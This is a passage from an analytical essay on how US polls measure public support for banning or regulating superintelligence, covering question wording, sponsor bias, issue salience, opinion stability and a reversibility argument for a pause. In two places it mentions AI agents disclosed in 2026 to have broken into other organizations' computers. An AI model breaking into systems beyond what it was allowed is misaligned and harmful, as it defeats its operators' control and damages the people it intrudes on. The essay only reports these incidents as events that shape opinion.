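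A survey question can also present AI's benefits as a moral reason to create it. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, 35.6% agreed that, given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create AI, and fewer disagreed. Nearly half disagreed with another statement in the survey, that creating AI would be wrong. Because people tend to agree with survey statements, this disagreement probably reflects a real view. Both statements were about AI in general, not superintelligence specifically.

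The most useful trade-off to ask about would be the chance of catastrophe people would accept in return for superintelligence's benefits, but neither FLI's report nor the AI Policy Institute's questionnaire includes such a question. FLI did ask how likely advanced AI was to cause significant harm if developed without proper safeguards, and two-thirds of adults put the chance at 61% or more. These estimates don't show how much risk people would tolerate, which they may not have decided.

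Health economists use a method called the standard gamble. They ask a patient to choose between staying as she is and a treatment that will cure her with probability 1 − *p* and kill her with probability *p*. They then vary *p* until she has no preference. If a full cure has the value 1, death 0, and her present condition *u*, then *u* equals 1 − *p* at that point, so a patient who values her present life at 0.95 would accept a risk of death of up to 5%. A pollster could ask respondents to choose between life as it is now and a gamble on superintelligence, which would lead either to a world where most diseases are cured or to extinction.

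The answers would let people compare the highest risk the public would accept with the developers' own estimates of the danger, such as the 25% chance attributed to Anthropic's chief executive. They would also be unreliable, because people judge small probabilities poorly and often give much the same answer to a risk of one in a thousand as to one in ten thousand. Many respondents might refuse to accept any risk to other people's lives, which would also be useful to know.

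### Who writes the question

Sponsors influence poll results most by choosing which answers to offer. FLI, which campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe, offered that prohibition as an answer and found a majority against building superintelligence now. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates oversight, offered mandatory standards and found a majority for them. Neither sponsor had to cheat to get its result, because each asked about the policy it favored and the public liked both policies.

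The AI Policy Institute says in *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* that Daniel Colson founded it to advocate oversight that would reduce potential catastrophic risks from AI, and that its core mission is to demonstrate that the public has valid concerns. An organization with that mission has little reason to publish a poll in which the public seems unconcerned. However, the institute published the complete wording of its June questions, including the pairing in which the ban lost by three to one, so readers can check its conclusions.

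The AI Policy Institute also had YouGov repeat some of its questions in 2023 with identical wording, and it reports that the results were close. This is good evidence that its panel of volunteers resembles YouGov's, but it does not show that the questions were fair, because a leading question would lead YouGov's respondents too.

*Polling as Propaganda*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, criticizes the survey wording in a report on AI and the cost of living by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm. ITIF objects that respondents had to choose between helping American workers, even if that limits technology companies' profits, and giving those companies incentives, even if they profit while eliminating jobs. It also objects to a statement, endorsed by 64%, about an economy "already rigged for the elite". The last part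 of the survey tested an advertisement claiming that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure for which ITIF finds no credible basis. According to ITIF, the final slide shows that the survey aimed to find messages that increase support for Democrats.

These are fair criticisms of the questions about jobs and profits. The 64% is not a neutral measurement, because respondents who thought AI would help both workers and companies could not say so. But ITIF identifies no fault in the wording of the superintelligence question, on which Blue Rose found that 69% of Americans thought a superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful. It dismisses that result as a "science-fiction hypothetical" and says that another result from the same survey, in which 44% were optimistic about AI's future and 41% pessimistic, reflects actual public sentiment. ITIF is choosing the number it likes, as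 it accuses Blue Rose of doing. Both results can be true, because people can be optimistic about AI in general and still fear superintelligence.

ITIF has interests too, and is not a neutral judge of AI polling. It promotes technological innovation, has received funding from technology companies, and argues in the same article that raising productivity necessarily eliminates some jobs and lowers prices. Whether its criticism of particular questions is right depends on those questions, not on who funds it. ITIF also concedes that the underlying public anxieties are real.

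University pollsters and news agencies have less at stake than advocates, and their results on regulation agree with the advocates' results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. An independent pollster could similarly test support for prohibition by describing superintelligence once and offering four options in a single list: a permanent ban, a ban until scientists confirm that it is safe, mandatory standards, and no new rules. The pollster could also tell half the sample the drawbacks of each option, to see how much support each one keeps.

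## Whether low salience weakens a refusal

A well-worded poll could show that most people want superintelligence banned until it is safe, without showing that they care much about the issue. Jain's figures suggest that many do not, since far more voters thought human extinction from AI was likely than put AI among their top issues. Critics conclude that companies need not stop because of a refusal that would change almost nobody's vote.

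### What salience is

Salience is how much weight an issue has in a person's thinking and voting. The direction of her opinion is which side she takes, its intensity is how strongly she feels, and its certainty is how sure she is.

How often people think about an issue doesn't always match how strongly they feel about it. Someone who doubts that anyone can build superintelligence may still oppose it, feel strongly about it whenever the subject comes up, and then not think about it for months. Conversely, many drivers notice gasoline prices every week without having a firm view of what the government should do about them.

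Most of the polls that campaigners cite measure which side people favor but not how much they care, and the same is true of some questions that mention voting. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of voters told Quinnipiac they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who wants stricter guardrails on AI. Almost anyone who favors guardrails will say that, whether AI is their top concern or a minor one.

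### Why measures of salience disagree

Pollsters can ask people to name the most important problem in their own words, rate each issue on a list, or pick one or a few issues from a list. Gallup has long asked an open question about the most important problem facing the country, and it also asks voters to rate issues before elections. The table compares answers to the open question from September 2026, reported in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, with ratings that Gallup collected from 1,057 registered voters in October, reported in UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*.

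| Issue | Named as the most important problem | Rated "extremely important" to their vote |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 31% (all economic problems) | 50% |
| Healthcare | 3% | 50% |
| War in Iran | 7% (war in the Middle East) | 47% |
| Immigration | 10% | about 40% |
| Climate change | 1% (all environmental problems) | 29% |

Healthcare ties with the economy when people rate issues and falls behind immigration when they have to name a problem themselves. The open question went to all adults rather than to registered voters, but that cannot explain a 47-point gap.

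Answers to the open-ended question depend on what comes to mind in a few seconds. The question is also about problems, and Christopher Wlezien points out in *On the Salience of Political Issues* (2005) that an issue can be important to someone who doesn't currently see it as a problem, as national defense often is in peacetime. People asked about the country's problems today are unlikely to name a technology that does not exist yet.

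Ratings can overstate an issue's importance, because respondents can call every issue important. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), the shares of registered voters who called each of 16 issues "very important" to their vote add up to 823%, so the average voter gave that answer for about eight issues. When people must pick one issue, the shares total at most 100%, and an issue that many people rank second or third but few rank first gets a very small share.

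The format of a poll question can greatly change how important an issue appears, as polling on the national debt shows. In Gallup's September survey, 2% named the deficit or the debt as the most important problem. Rowland (2026), in *Poll*, reports that 13% of registered voters chose the debt and government spending when a pollster let them pick their top three issues out of 21. In an October AP-NORC survey, about half of registered voters wanted Congress to make reducing the deficit a high priority, according to Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*.

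Open and list questions give more similar results for the top issue. Napolitan News Service (2026) asks both kinds and finds economic issues first in each. Either format will therefore show that AI does not outrank the cost of living.

### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

After the congressional elections of 3 November 2026, pollsters published seemingly contradictory figures on AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from exit polls that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. A repost of CNN's results breaks this down into 23% who called AI and data centers crucial to their vote and 33% who called them a major factor. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes Brent Buchanan, whose Republican firm Cygnal also polled voters after the election, as saying that AI was "literally the bottom option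 at one percent of what drove their vote."

CBS and CNN used the same interviews, so the results from one do not confirm the other's. According to the encyclopedia article *2026 United States elections*, the main television networks and the Associated Press shared one survey, the Voter Poll by the research firm SSRS. The survey covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

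Both sets of figures can be right. A voter may call the cost of living, government corruption and AI all crucial to her vote, but name only the cost of living when a pollster asks which single issue drove it. Other results make it likely that many voters were like her. CBS News (2026) found that roughly nine in ten called corruption a major factor, about as many as for the cost of living. *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, 2026) reports that more than half called corruption crucial, over twice CNN's figure for AI.

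When a poll lets people choose only one issue, most issues get few votes. Mediafax's *Americanii s-au întors împotriva lui Trump. Sondaj AP în ziua alegerilor* reports that when the Voter Poll asked for the most important issue facing the country, about four in ten chose the economy and three in ten the state of democracy. That left about three in ten for everything else. Yeni Şafak's *Over a third of Trump’s 2024 voters skipped midterms* (2026) reports that in an election-day poll by J.L. Partners, a third of voters picked the cost of living or the economy and no other issue got more than 9%.

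The table puts the measures of AI's salience in order, from the most demanding format to the least.

| What voters or adults did | Survey in 2026 | Share for AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named technology as the country's most important problem | Gallup, September | 1% | Gallup |
| Chose AI as what drove their vote | Cygnal, after the election | 1% | Mills |
| Put AI among their top two issues | Registered voters | 6% | Jain |
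| Wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for Congress | AP-NORC, October | About 40% | Boston 25 News |
| Called AI very important to their vote | Pew, published in October | 44% | Pew Research Center |
| Called AI data centers a major factor | Voter Poll, November | Over half | CBS News |

Gallup (2026) and its later table show that the category "advancement of computers/technology" reached 1% in April, August and September and stayed below half a percent in the other months from January on. The 1% may include people who had something other than AI in mind. In Pew's ratings, AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, and 54% of Democratic voters and 34% of Republican voters called it very important.

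AI is about as salient as climate policy. Gallup found in September that 1% of respondents put each issue first, and Pew found that 44% called AI important and 41% said the same of climate and the environment.

Cygnal's figure is still bad news for campaigners. If each voter in Pew's survey had picked at random one of the issues they called very important, AI would have received about 5% of the picks (44 out of 823). It received 1% in Cygnal's poll, which suggests that people who care about AI usually care more about something else. But when Buchanan asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, his respondents also placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. They had a view about what the government should do, even though it rarely decided their vote.

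People may also misjudge what decides their vote. Morris (2026), in *ICE cost Republicans more votes than inflation did in 2026*, compared voters' ratings of President Trump on different issues with how they planned to vote. He found that ratings on immigration mattered at least as much as ratings on prices, although much post-election coverage credited prices. His evidence is a correlation, and voters who had turned against Trump for other reasons may also have rated him lower on immigration. Still, his finding is a reason not to treat an issue's rank in a list as an exact measure of its influence on votes.

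### Data centers, jobs and superintelligence

None of these figures measures the salience of superintelligence. The exit poll asked about data centers, which people would still have reasons to dislike if every AI system were perfectly safe. In June, Reuters (2026) reported that 57% of 4,531 Americans would oppose a data center in their community and 77% worried that AI would make electricity more expensive. Tim Malloy of Quinnipiac cited noise, energy use and the environment.

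Opposition to data centers is intense as well as broad. When Pew asked registered voters about political leaders who support building them nearby, 43% said they dislike such leaders "a lot" and 3% said they like them a lot. Opponents of development also won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in November.

Jobs are another separate worry. In Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), half of adults were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, slightly more than the 48% who were very concerned about people being unable to find work. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, met young union members who feared that AI would eliminate the careers they were starting. A law that banned superintelligence but left today's models on the market would do little for them.

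Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thinks broader anxieties about AI influenced how people viewed data centers, and CBS found that opinions of the two go together. Mamo said that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI" and felt that the world was slipping out of their control. Fear of superintelligence may be part of that feeling, but campaigners can't count every vote against a data center as a vote against superintelligence. If a pollster listed superintelligence separately, it would probably score lower than AI as a whole in every row of the table.

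### The intensity problem

In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), Robert Dahl asked whether a majority that hardly cares should prevail over a minority that cares a great deal. Majority rule gives weak and strong preferences equal weight. Suppose 60% of a country mildly dislikes the religious slaughter of animals, and 5% cannot eat meat without it. A ban would follow the majority's wishes, but most of its supporters would barely notice if it failed, while the minority would lose something central to their lives if it passed.

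Critics of the polls can make the same argument about superintelligence. Most of the 64% who answered "not yet" or "never" in the Future of Life Institute's poll probably don't think about the subject often, while some researchers have devoted their careers to it and some patients are waiting for cures. On this view, a prohibition would sacrifice what a few people care about most to satisfy the majority's mild preference.

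Philip Converse proposed in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) that the public consists largely of "issue publics", small groups that each follow a few subjects closely and ignore the rest. Jon Krosnick found in 1990 that people who consider an issue personally important hold steadier opinions on it and give it more weight when choosing a candidate. If these findings apply to AI, politicians who want to know how voters will react should ask the few percent who rank it among their top issues.

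The polls don't show that those few percent favor building superintelligence, and some of them campaign against it. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, six times as many people chose the strictest answer as the most permissive. This is a crude sign that people with strong feelings favor caution, since someone can choose an extreme answer without caring much about the issue. A pollster could test this by asking people who rank AI among their top issues what they want done about superintelligence and reporting their answers separately.

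Dahl found no constitutional rule that would reliably protect intense minorities. The US Senate, for example, gives extra weight to people in small states whether or not they feel strongly. Political funding is also an unreliable sign of intensity, because it reflects wealth as well as conviction. Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in 2025, which a retired teacher with equally strong views could not match.

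The slaughter case also differs because people who keep a religious diet, like the worshippers in Masley's mosque example, put nobody else's life at risk, while developers of superintelligence would endanger the majority along with themselves. Dahl's problem is a reason to hesitate before a mildly interested majority restricts a minority, but it doesn't show that a passionate minority may endanger everyone else. Critics who think the danger is negligible can still use the argument, so its strength depends on how large the danger is, which polls cannot settle.

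### Why people rank a grave danger low

Rare catastrophes seldom rank high among public concerns except just after one has happened. In the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, 46% of Americans told Gallup that terrorism was the country's top problem. By August 2026, fewer than 1% did, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026). Under half a percent named diseases and viruses in September 2026, six years after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. These low figures don't show that Americans no longer mind lax airport security or careless experiments with viruses.

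Karlyn Bowman, who has studied public opinion since the 1970s, gave Rowland a similar explanation for why the national debt ranks low. She said everyone feels price rises, while the debt is more abstract and people do not think about it in their daily lives. The federal government spent more on interest that year than on national defense, yet voters named inflation among their top three issues more than three times as often as the debt.

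Anthony Downs added a reason based on incentives in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Learning about a policy takes time, and one vote almost never decides an election. Even in a close House race with 300,000 voters, the chance that a single vote breaks a tie is about one in tens of thousands, and the winner is one of 435 representatives. A sensible voter may therefore not look into a subject, however much depends on it. The same reasoning applies to inflation, but people learn about prices without trying whenever they shop.

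An issue can affect a voter's choice only if she also sees a difference between the candidates on it. In a simple version of Downs's model, an issue's effect on her vote is *w* × *d*, where *w* is how much she cares about it and *d* is how far apart the candidates are. Suppose she gives superintelligence a weight of 10 and prices a weight of 3. If both candidates avoid superintelligence, its effect is 10 × 0 = 0, while a gap of 2 on prices has an effect of 3 × 2 = 6. She would truthfully tell Cygnal that prices drove her vote. Many voters in 2026 were probably in this position, since Sanders and Casar introduced their bill less than six weeks before the election and the groups affiliated with Leading the Future supported candidates from both parties.

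Even so, a woman who believed her house would probably burn down this year would think of little else, whether or not she could do anything about it by voting. Jain's respondents who thought extinction likely but still put two other issues ahead of AI may not have believed it the way they believe gasoline is expensive. Low salience doesn't show that they are wrong, but it is some evidence that their answers express a vague worry rather than a considered forecast.

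### Low priority, permission and mandates

Even if most opposition to superintelligence is loosely held, that does not give developers permission to build it. A tenant may care far less about the boiler in her basement than about her wages or her children's school, but her silence on the matter does not entitle her landlord to install a dangerous one. If she does ask the landlord not to, even absent-mindedly, that still counts as a refusal.

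Salience matters more for what a poll can predict than for whether it shows a refusal. A majority that rarely thinks about superintelligence will probably not punish a senator who ignores it, and people in Congress know this. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff in the spring which issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Of these staff, 93% put inflation and the cost of living in their top three, and 6% put AI or data centers there.

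Those expectations weaken one argument in the companies' favor, that elected governments have accepted development by not stopping it. If members of Congress leave the subject alone because they expect no voter to notice, their inaction is weak evidence of what the public accepts. Lobbyists and donors do notice, and they face less resistance on a subject of low salience.

The election result is no better as evidence that voters approved of racing ahead. Dahl argued in *Myth of the Presidential Mandate* (1990) that winning an election does not show that voters endorsed the winner's specific policies. CBS credits Trump's 2024 victory partly to voters' worries about the economy and their trust in him to fix it. In AP-NORC's October survey, only about two in ten voters wanted Congress to prioritize supporting his agenda, half as many as wanted it to prioritize new laws on AI. Critics who say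 that AI drove too few votes in 2026 to show refusal have to accept that the same is true of approval.

A defender of the companies can answer that nobody needs a mandate to leave a lawful business alone. The Trump administration has done more than that. It has made rapid AI development a priority and told federal agencies to speed up permits for the infrastructure. As an elected president, Trump had the authority to give those orders, but he can't claim that voters chose them. The salience of AI does not affect the dispute over premise 2, which is about whether the companies themselves need permission.

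Congress can also change how much voters care. If both chambers held recorded votes on a pause or a safety test, candidates would have positions on superintelligence to defend in 2028, and voters who care about it could choose between candidates who differ on it.

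## Whether the opinions are stable

People who rarely think about a subject may have no opinion on it until a pollster asks. Researchers call an answer invented on the spot a nonattitude. The campaigners' argument depends on a stable majority against building superintelligence, but a majority of nonattitudes could disappear by the next interview without any event or argument to explain the change.

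### Converse's evidence for random answers

Philip Converse based his idea of issue publics partly on interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered at random. Converse estimated from voting records that 18 in 20 members of Congress would have kept their positions over two years.

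People can have good reasons to change their minds in two years, but Converse found a sign that most respondents had not. Their 1960 answers could be predicted as well from their 1956 answers as from their 1958 answers. If opinions had shifted gradually, the 1958 answers would have predicted them better.

He explained this by dividing the public into people with fixed opinions and people who answer at random. If *s* is the share with fixed opinions, the share who take the same side twice is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. When that share is 13 in 20, or 0.65, *s* is 0.3, so about seven people in ten would have had no real opinion on a typical question.

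Converse could test this. If he was right, anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews was answering at random, so the switchers' second and third answers should have been unrelated. His prediction was almost exactly right for the question of whether government should leave housing and electric power to private business, where he put fewer than one American in five in the issue public. The fit was slightly worse on other questions, and he suggested that a few respondents had really changed their minds.

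Opinions about familiar groups lasted longest. Party loyalty was by far the most stable, and views on foreign aid and federal housing changed most. Superintelligence is at least as remote from daily life as foreign aid, so Converse would presumably have expected unstable answers about it. But campaigners often talk about a familiar group instead. Axios quoted Sanders as saying that humanity's future could not be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". Converse expected feelings about big business to be reasonably stable, so some support for the Sanders-Casar bill may come from a real and lasting dislike of technology companies rather than from an opinion about superintelligence.

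### Vague minds or vague questions

Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that most people have stable views and that survey questions measure them badly. Suppose each answer consists of a person's true position plus an error that varies from one interview to the next. The correlation between any two interviews then equals the share of the variation in answers that comes from true positions, however far apart the interviews are. Converse had found the same flat pattern, so we can't tell from the pattern alone which of them is right.

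Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, summarize the dispute as one between "vague minds" and "vague questions". Achen blamed the questions, because errors were nearly as large among educated and politically interested respondents as among everyone else. Converse blamed the minds. He found that people who had raised a subject themselves earlier in the interview gave answers about it that were almost as stable as party loyalty, so the questions worked well enough for people who already cared.

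If the instability comes from the questions, asking several of them should help, because the errors partly cancel. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, averaged many questions on the same broad subject, such as government's role in the economy, and found that the unstable preferences became stable. If a single question has a reliability of *r*, the share of the variation in answers that comes from true positions, a standard formula gives the average of *k* similar questions a reliability of *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* at 0.4, five questions reach 0.77 and ten reach 0.87. The formula assumes that the errors are independent, so averaging does not remove a bias that all the questions share.

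The AI Policy Institute put many questions about controlling AI to the same likely voters in June 2026. An average of each voter's answers would measure her caution about AI better than any single percentage does, but it would give less information about which policy she wants. A voter can consistently favor caution and still waver between guardrails and a ban, and most of the ban's supporters in that survey apparently preferred guardrails. Ansolabehere and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence of a stable wish for caution than of a stable wish for a ban.

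### Answers built from whatever comes to mind

In May 1987, a teacher told interviewers that the country faced an educational crisis and that government should spend much more. A month later, the same teacher wanted spending cut because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, argue that such a person has opinions both times but thinks of different ones in each interview.

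Their theory consists of three axioms:

1. Most people hold opposing considerations on most issues. A consideration is a reason for favoring one side.
2. People answer a survey question by averaging the considerations that come to mind at that moment.
3. Chance partly determines which considerations come to mind, but people are somewhat more likely to recall those they have thought about recently.

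Zaller and Feldman tested the theory on a national sample, interviewing 457 people in May 1987 and 360 in June. They asked half the sample to say what each part of a question brought to mind before answering it. On each of three subjects (jobs, public services and aid to Black Americans), about three-quarters of this group showed some conflict or ambivalence. The other half explained their thoughts just after answering, and their explanations closely matched their answers (correlations of about 0.7). The answers reflected real thoughts, but only as they stood at that moment.

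Most people probably also see reasons both to welcome and to oppose AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 57% of citizens expect AI to benefit medical research, but only 19% expect it to benefit the economy and 17% mental health. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican quoted in the Los Angeles Times, called AI "wonderful for certain applications" but worried that it would make people lazy. Someone may answer a pollster differently after reading about a new drug than after reading about layoffs.

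However, people with mixed feelings about AI do not always have mixed views on policy. About a third of Annenberg's respondents expected equally good and bad effects, and 57% of this group said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Even among people who expected a very positive impact, 43% said the same. Support for some regulation does not seem to depend much on whether people are thinking of cures or layoffs when they answer. Support for banning superintelligence, which Annenberg did not ask about, might depend on this more.

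### What random answers do to a majority

Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argued in *The Rational Public* (1992) that public opinion can be stable even when individuals' opinions are not. They collected more than a thousand policy questions that pollsters had repeated since the 1930s, and on over half of them public opinion had not changed significantly.

In one of Zaller and Feldman's examples, interviewers asked the same Americans in January and June 1980 whether the country should try hard to get along with Russia. Only about half gave the same answer twice, and about one in eight switched from one side to the other. Yet the share who favored cooperation was 41% in January and 43% in June, because the changes in opposite directions nearly canceled out.

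Random answers leave a total steady, but they also distort it. People who answer by coin flip split evenly, so they pull any majority toward half. The 68% to 25% result in the Data for Progress poll on the Sanders-Casar proposal means 73% support among those who took a side. Suppose that 40% of them answered by coin flip. If *q* is the level of support among the other 60%, then

0.73 = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × *q*,

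and *q* is about 0.88. Support among people with a real opinion would be higher than the poll suggests. Coin-flippers cannot have been more than about 54% of those who took a side, because at that point everyone with a real opinion would have to be a supporter.

The table shows what different amounts of guessing would imply for the whole sample, including the 7% who took no side.

| Share of side-takers who answered by coin flip | Real supporters | Real opponents | No real opinion |
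|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 25% | 7% |
| 20% | 59% | 16% | 26% |
| 40% | 49% | 6% | 44% |
| 54% (the maximum) | 43% | 0% | 57% |

Critics can still point out that if 40% of respondents were guessing, real supporters would be just short of half of all likely voters, so campaigners could not claim that most voters support the proposal. Campaigners could still claim that supporters outnumber opponents by almost eight to one. A legislature can act on that margin, since few laws have the considered support of half the adult population, but it is weaker evidence of support than the majority campaigners describe.

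Systematic bias is a different objection because it can create a majority where none exists. Automatic agreement, for example, could produce the 73% only if about 46% of those who took a side always said yes and the rest split evenly (0.46 + 0.27 = 0.73). The available evidence suggests the share who always say yes is much smaller. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 AIMS survey, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI down, and 37% opposed it when the question asked about opposition instead. These shares add up to 108%, which suggests that at least 8% of people would agree with either version. The same calculation gives 17% for Schuman and Presser's opposite statements about crime.

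Interviewing people twice would not expose habitual agreement, because someone who always says yes would give the same answer both times and appear to have firm convictions. Stable answers may therefore still be biased, and finding that many answers are random does not show that the majority is an artifact.

Zaller and Feldman's theory also explains how individual instability can become a shared bias. If everyone has just heard the same news, they think of the same considerations, and their errors no longer cancel out. An earlier survey question can have the same effect. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans were willing to admit communist reporters to the United States. When interviewers first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters, the figure was 73%.

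News may have influenced the Data for Progress result in the same way, although the most dramatic story of that week probably came too late. According to Common Dreams, the poll appeared one day after the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that its developers were "gambling with our lives", so the pollster must have finished most or all of its interviews before his warning spread. Respondents could still have been thinking of earlier reports of AI agents hacking into other organizations' computers.

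### What repeated questions show

The best evidence of a trend comes from one pollster asking the same question repeatedly, because comparisons between different polls can't show whether opinion changed or only the wording did. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked several questions about AI in April 2025 and again in March 2026.

| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% | 55% |
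| AI will do more good than harm in my daily life | 38% | 34% |
| No opinion on harm or good in daily life | 18% | 11% |
| AI will do more harm than good in education | 54% | 64% |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 56% | 70% |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% | 74% |
| I have used AI to research a topic | 37% | 51% |

The 2026 poll of 1,397 adults has a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the earlier sample was about as large, the margin for a difference between the two polls is about 4.7 points, so the 5-point rise on regulation could be mostly chance, but the 11-point rise in expected harm is too large for that. The 11 points match a 7-point fall in the share with no opinion and a 4-point fall in the share expecting more good. Many people seem to have moved from no opinion to a negative one, and the net movement among people who already had a view was also toward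 harm. These questions concern daily life, schools and jobs, so they are indirect evidence of opinion on superintelligence.

Pew has asked a similar question for longer. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% in 2021, 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2025. Concern jumped after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and then stayed at about the same level.

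Older surveys are mainly useful as history. A survey that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published in January 2019 asked Americans about machines able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person, and 31% supported developing them while 27% opposed it. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 63% supported a ban on artificial general intelligence smarter than humans. That is close to the Future of Life Institute's 64% in 2025 and between the 58% and 68% in the September 2026 polls. The questions differed too much to form a trend line, but the majorities stayed similar in size over three years despite very different wordings and events.

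The effect of the break-ins by AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 is harder to measure. The share who called AI's pace too fast was 63% in Pew's February poll and 64% in AP-NORC's late September poll, but 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll took a position. Among people who gave a definite answer, the "too fast" share was about 75% in Pew's poll and 65% in AP-NORC's. YouGov's 71% in May and the 50% of voters in a September poll would also suggest a fall, but those polls used different questions and samples. Neither comparison is good evidence that opinion moved, but both count against the claim that the summer's news created the "too fast" majority.

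The polls that campaigners cite report totals, which cannot show how many individuals changed their minds, just as the 41% and 43% on Russia did not. Quinnipiac's two polls used separate samples. To find out how many people hold a settled view on superintelligence, a pollster would have to interview the same people at least three times and apply Converse's test. NORC could do this by adding one question to three surveys of its AmeriSpeak panel. If people's first answers predicted their third answers as accurately as their second answers did, and many people had switched, much of the 64% would probably be noise.

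### Whether opinion that moves with events is unstable

People's answers may change because they have learned from events, as well as by chance. A juror who favored acquittal on Monday and conviction on Friday may have heard a new witness in between, and that change would not make her opinion a nonattitude.

Two tests help tell learning from drift. First, the event should be relevant to the opinion that changed. AI agents that break into computers without permission are evidence about whether companies can control more capable systems, and so is testimony from people inside the companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads research on controlling AI at Anthropic, said the risk from present models was low but put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. People who cannot check such an estimate still have reason to worry more when someone makes it about his own employer's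 field.

Second, the change should last after the news coverage ends. The most relevant data so far are Pew's, in which concern rose by about 15 points between 2021 and 2023 and was almost as high two years later. If the news had only brought a worry to mind temporarily, concern should have fallen as the subject became familiar. Quinnipiac's respondents also became more negative while their experience of AI grew. That is hard to reconcile with Chilson's argument that fear is outpacing experience, though the polls used separate samples and so cannot show whether the people who used AI more were the ones who became more worried.

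A critic could answer that people follow political leaders and celebrities rather than evidence. In a later paper, Zaller concedes that his book on mass opinion, which grew out of the same research, overstated this "top-down" influence and understated "the force of opinions that elites cannot easily shape". Republican opinion on AI may be an example. President Trump has rejected a slowdown, yet about half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast. But they have also heard other leaders, including Steve Bannon and the heads of AI companies who want a slowdown, and may be following them instead.

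Annenberg found another sign that leaders have not yet settled the public's views on AI. It asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight subjects better than Trump, and AI regulation drew the largest share of "about the same" answers, 24%. If the parties take opposite positions on AI, views may become more stable, because people would tie their opinions to their party loyalties. But the agreement across parties that campaigners now cite might then disappear.

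### What changeable opinion implies for an irreversible choice

Suppose the critics are right and the 2026 majority disappears by 2030. If Congress had banned superintelligence, a later Congress could lift the ban, and the country would have lost four years of whatever the technology offered. If Congress had allowed development and a superintelligence had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to reverse the decision. Unstable public opinion is therefore a reason to prefer the choice that a later public can undo.

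In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher formalized this reasoning in a paper on whether to develop natural areas that could not be restored. They showed that keeping an option open has a value of its own when people expect to learn more before they have to choose. In a simple version, let *p* be the chance that building superintelligence now leads to catastrophe, *L* the loss if it does, and *D* the loss from waiting until researchers can tell whether it would. Waiting is better if *p* × *L* is greater than *D*. If a catastrophe would be 50 times as bad as the delay, a chance of more than 2% is enough to justify waiting. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for the House in Michigan, made a similar argument when he said that even a 5% chance of disasters such as the release of a bioweapon was too great.

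The argument depends on learning something during the delay. A ban that also stopped research on controlling AI would leave everyone as ignorant in 2030 as in 2026, and *D* would grow. The argument also depends on the danger being irreversible. If a failed system could do only limited damage, companies might learn more by building it and correcting their mistakes, which is how most technologies became safer.

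Delay also does irreversible harm. About 60 million people die worldwide each year, and if superintelligence would cure major diseases, some of them would die because of the ban. Congress also cannot undo a superintelligence that another country builds while American companies wait. These objections raise *D*, perhaps by a lot, but they do not make the two mistakes equal, because humanity can recover from a delay, even though the people who die during it cannot, but could not recover from extinction.

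A ban may also be harder to lift than the reversibility argument assumes. Repeal would need the approval of both chambers and the president's signature, and 41 of the 100 senators can usually block a bill. A ban could therefore outlast the majority that wanted it by many years. The Sanders-Casar bill, as Sanders's Senate office describes it, sets an end point for its pause but none for its ban. A conditional prohibition fits the argument better because it can lapse without a new act of Congress.

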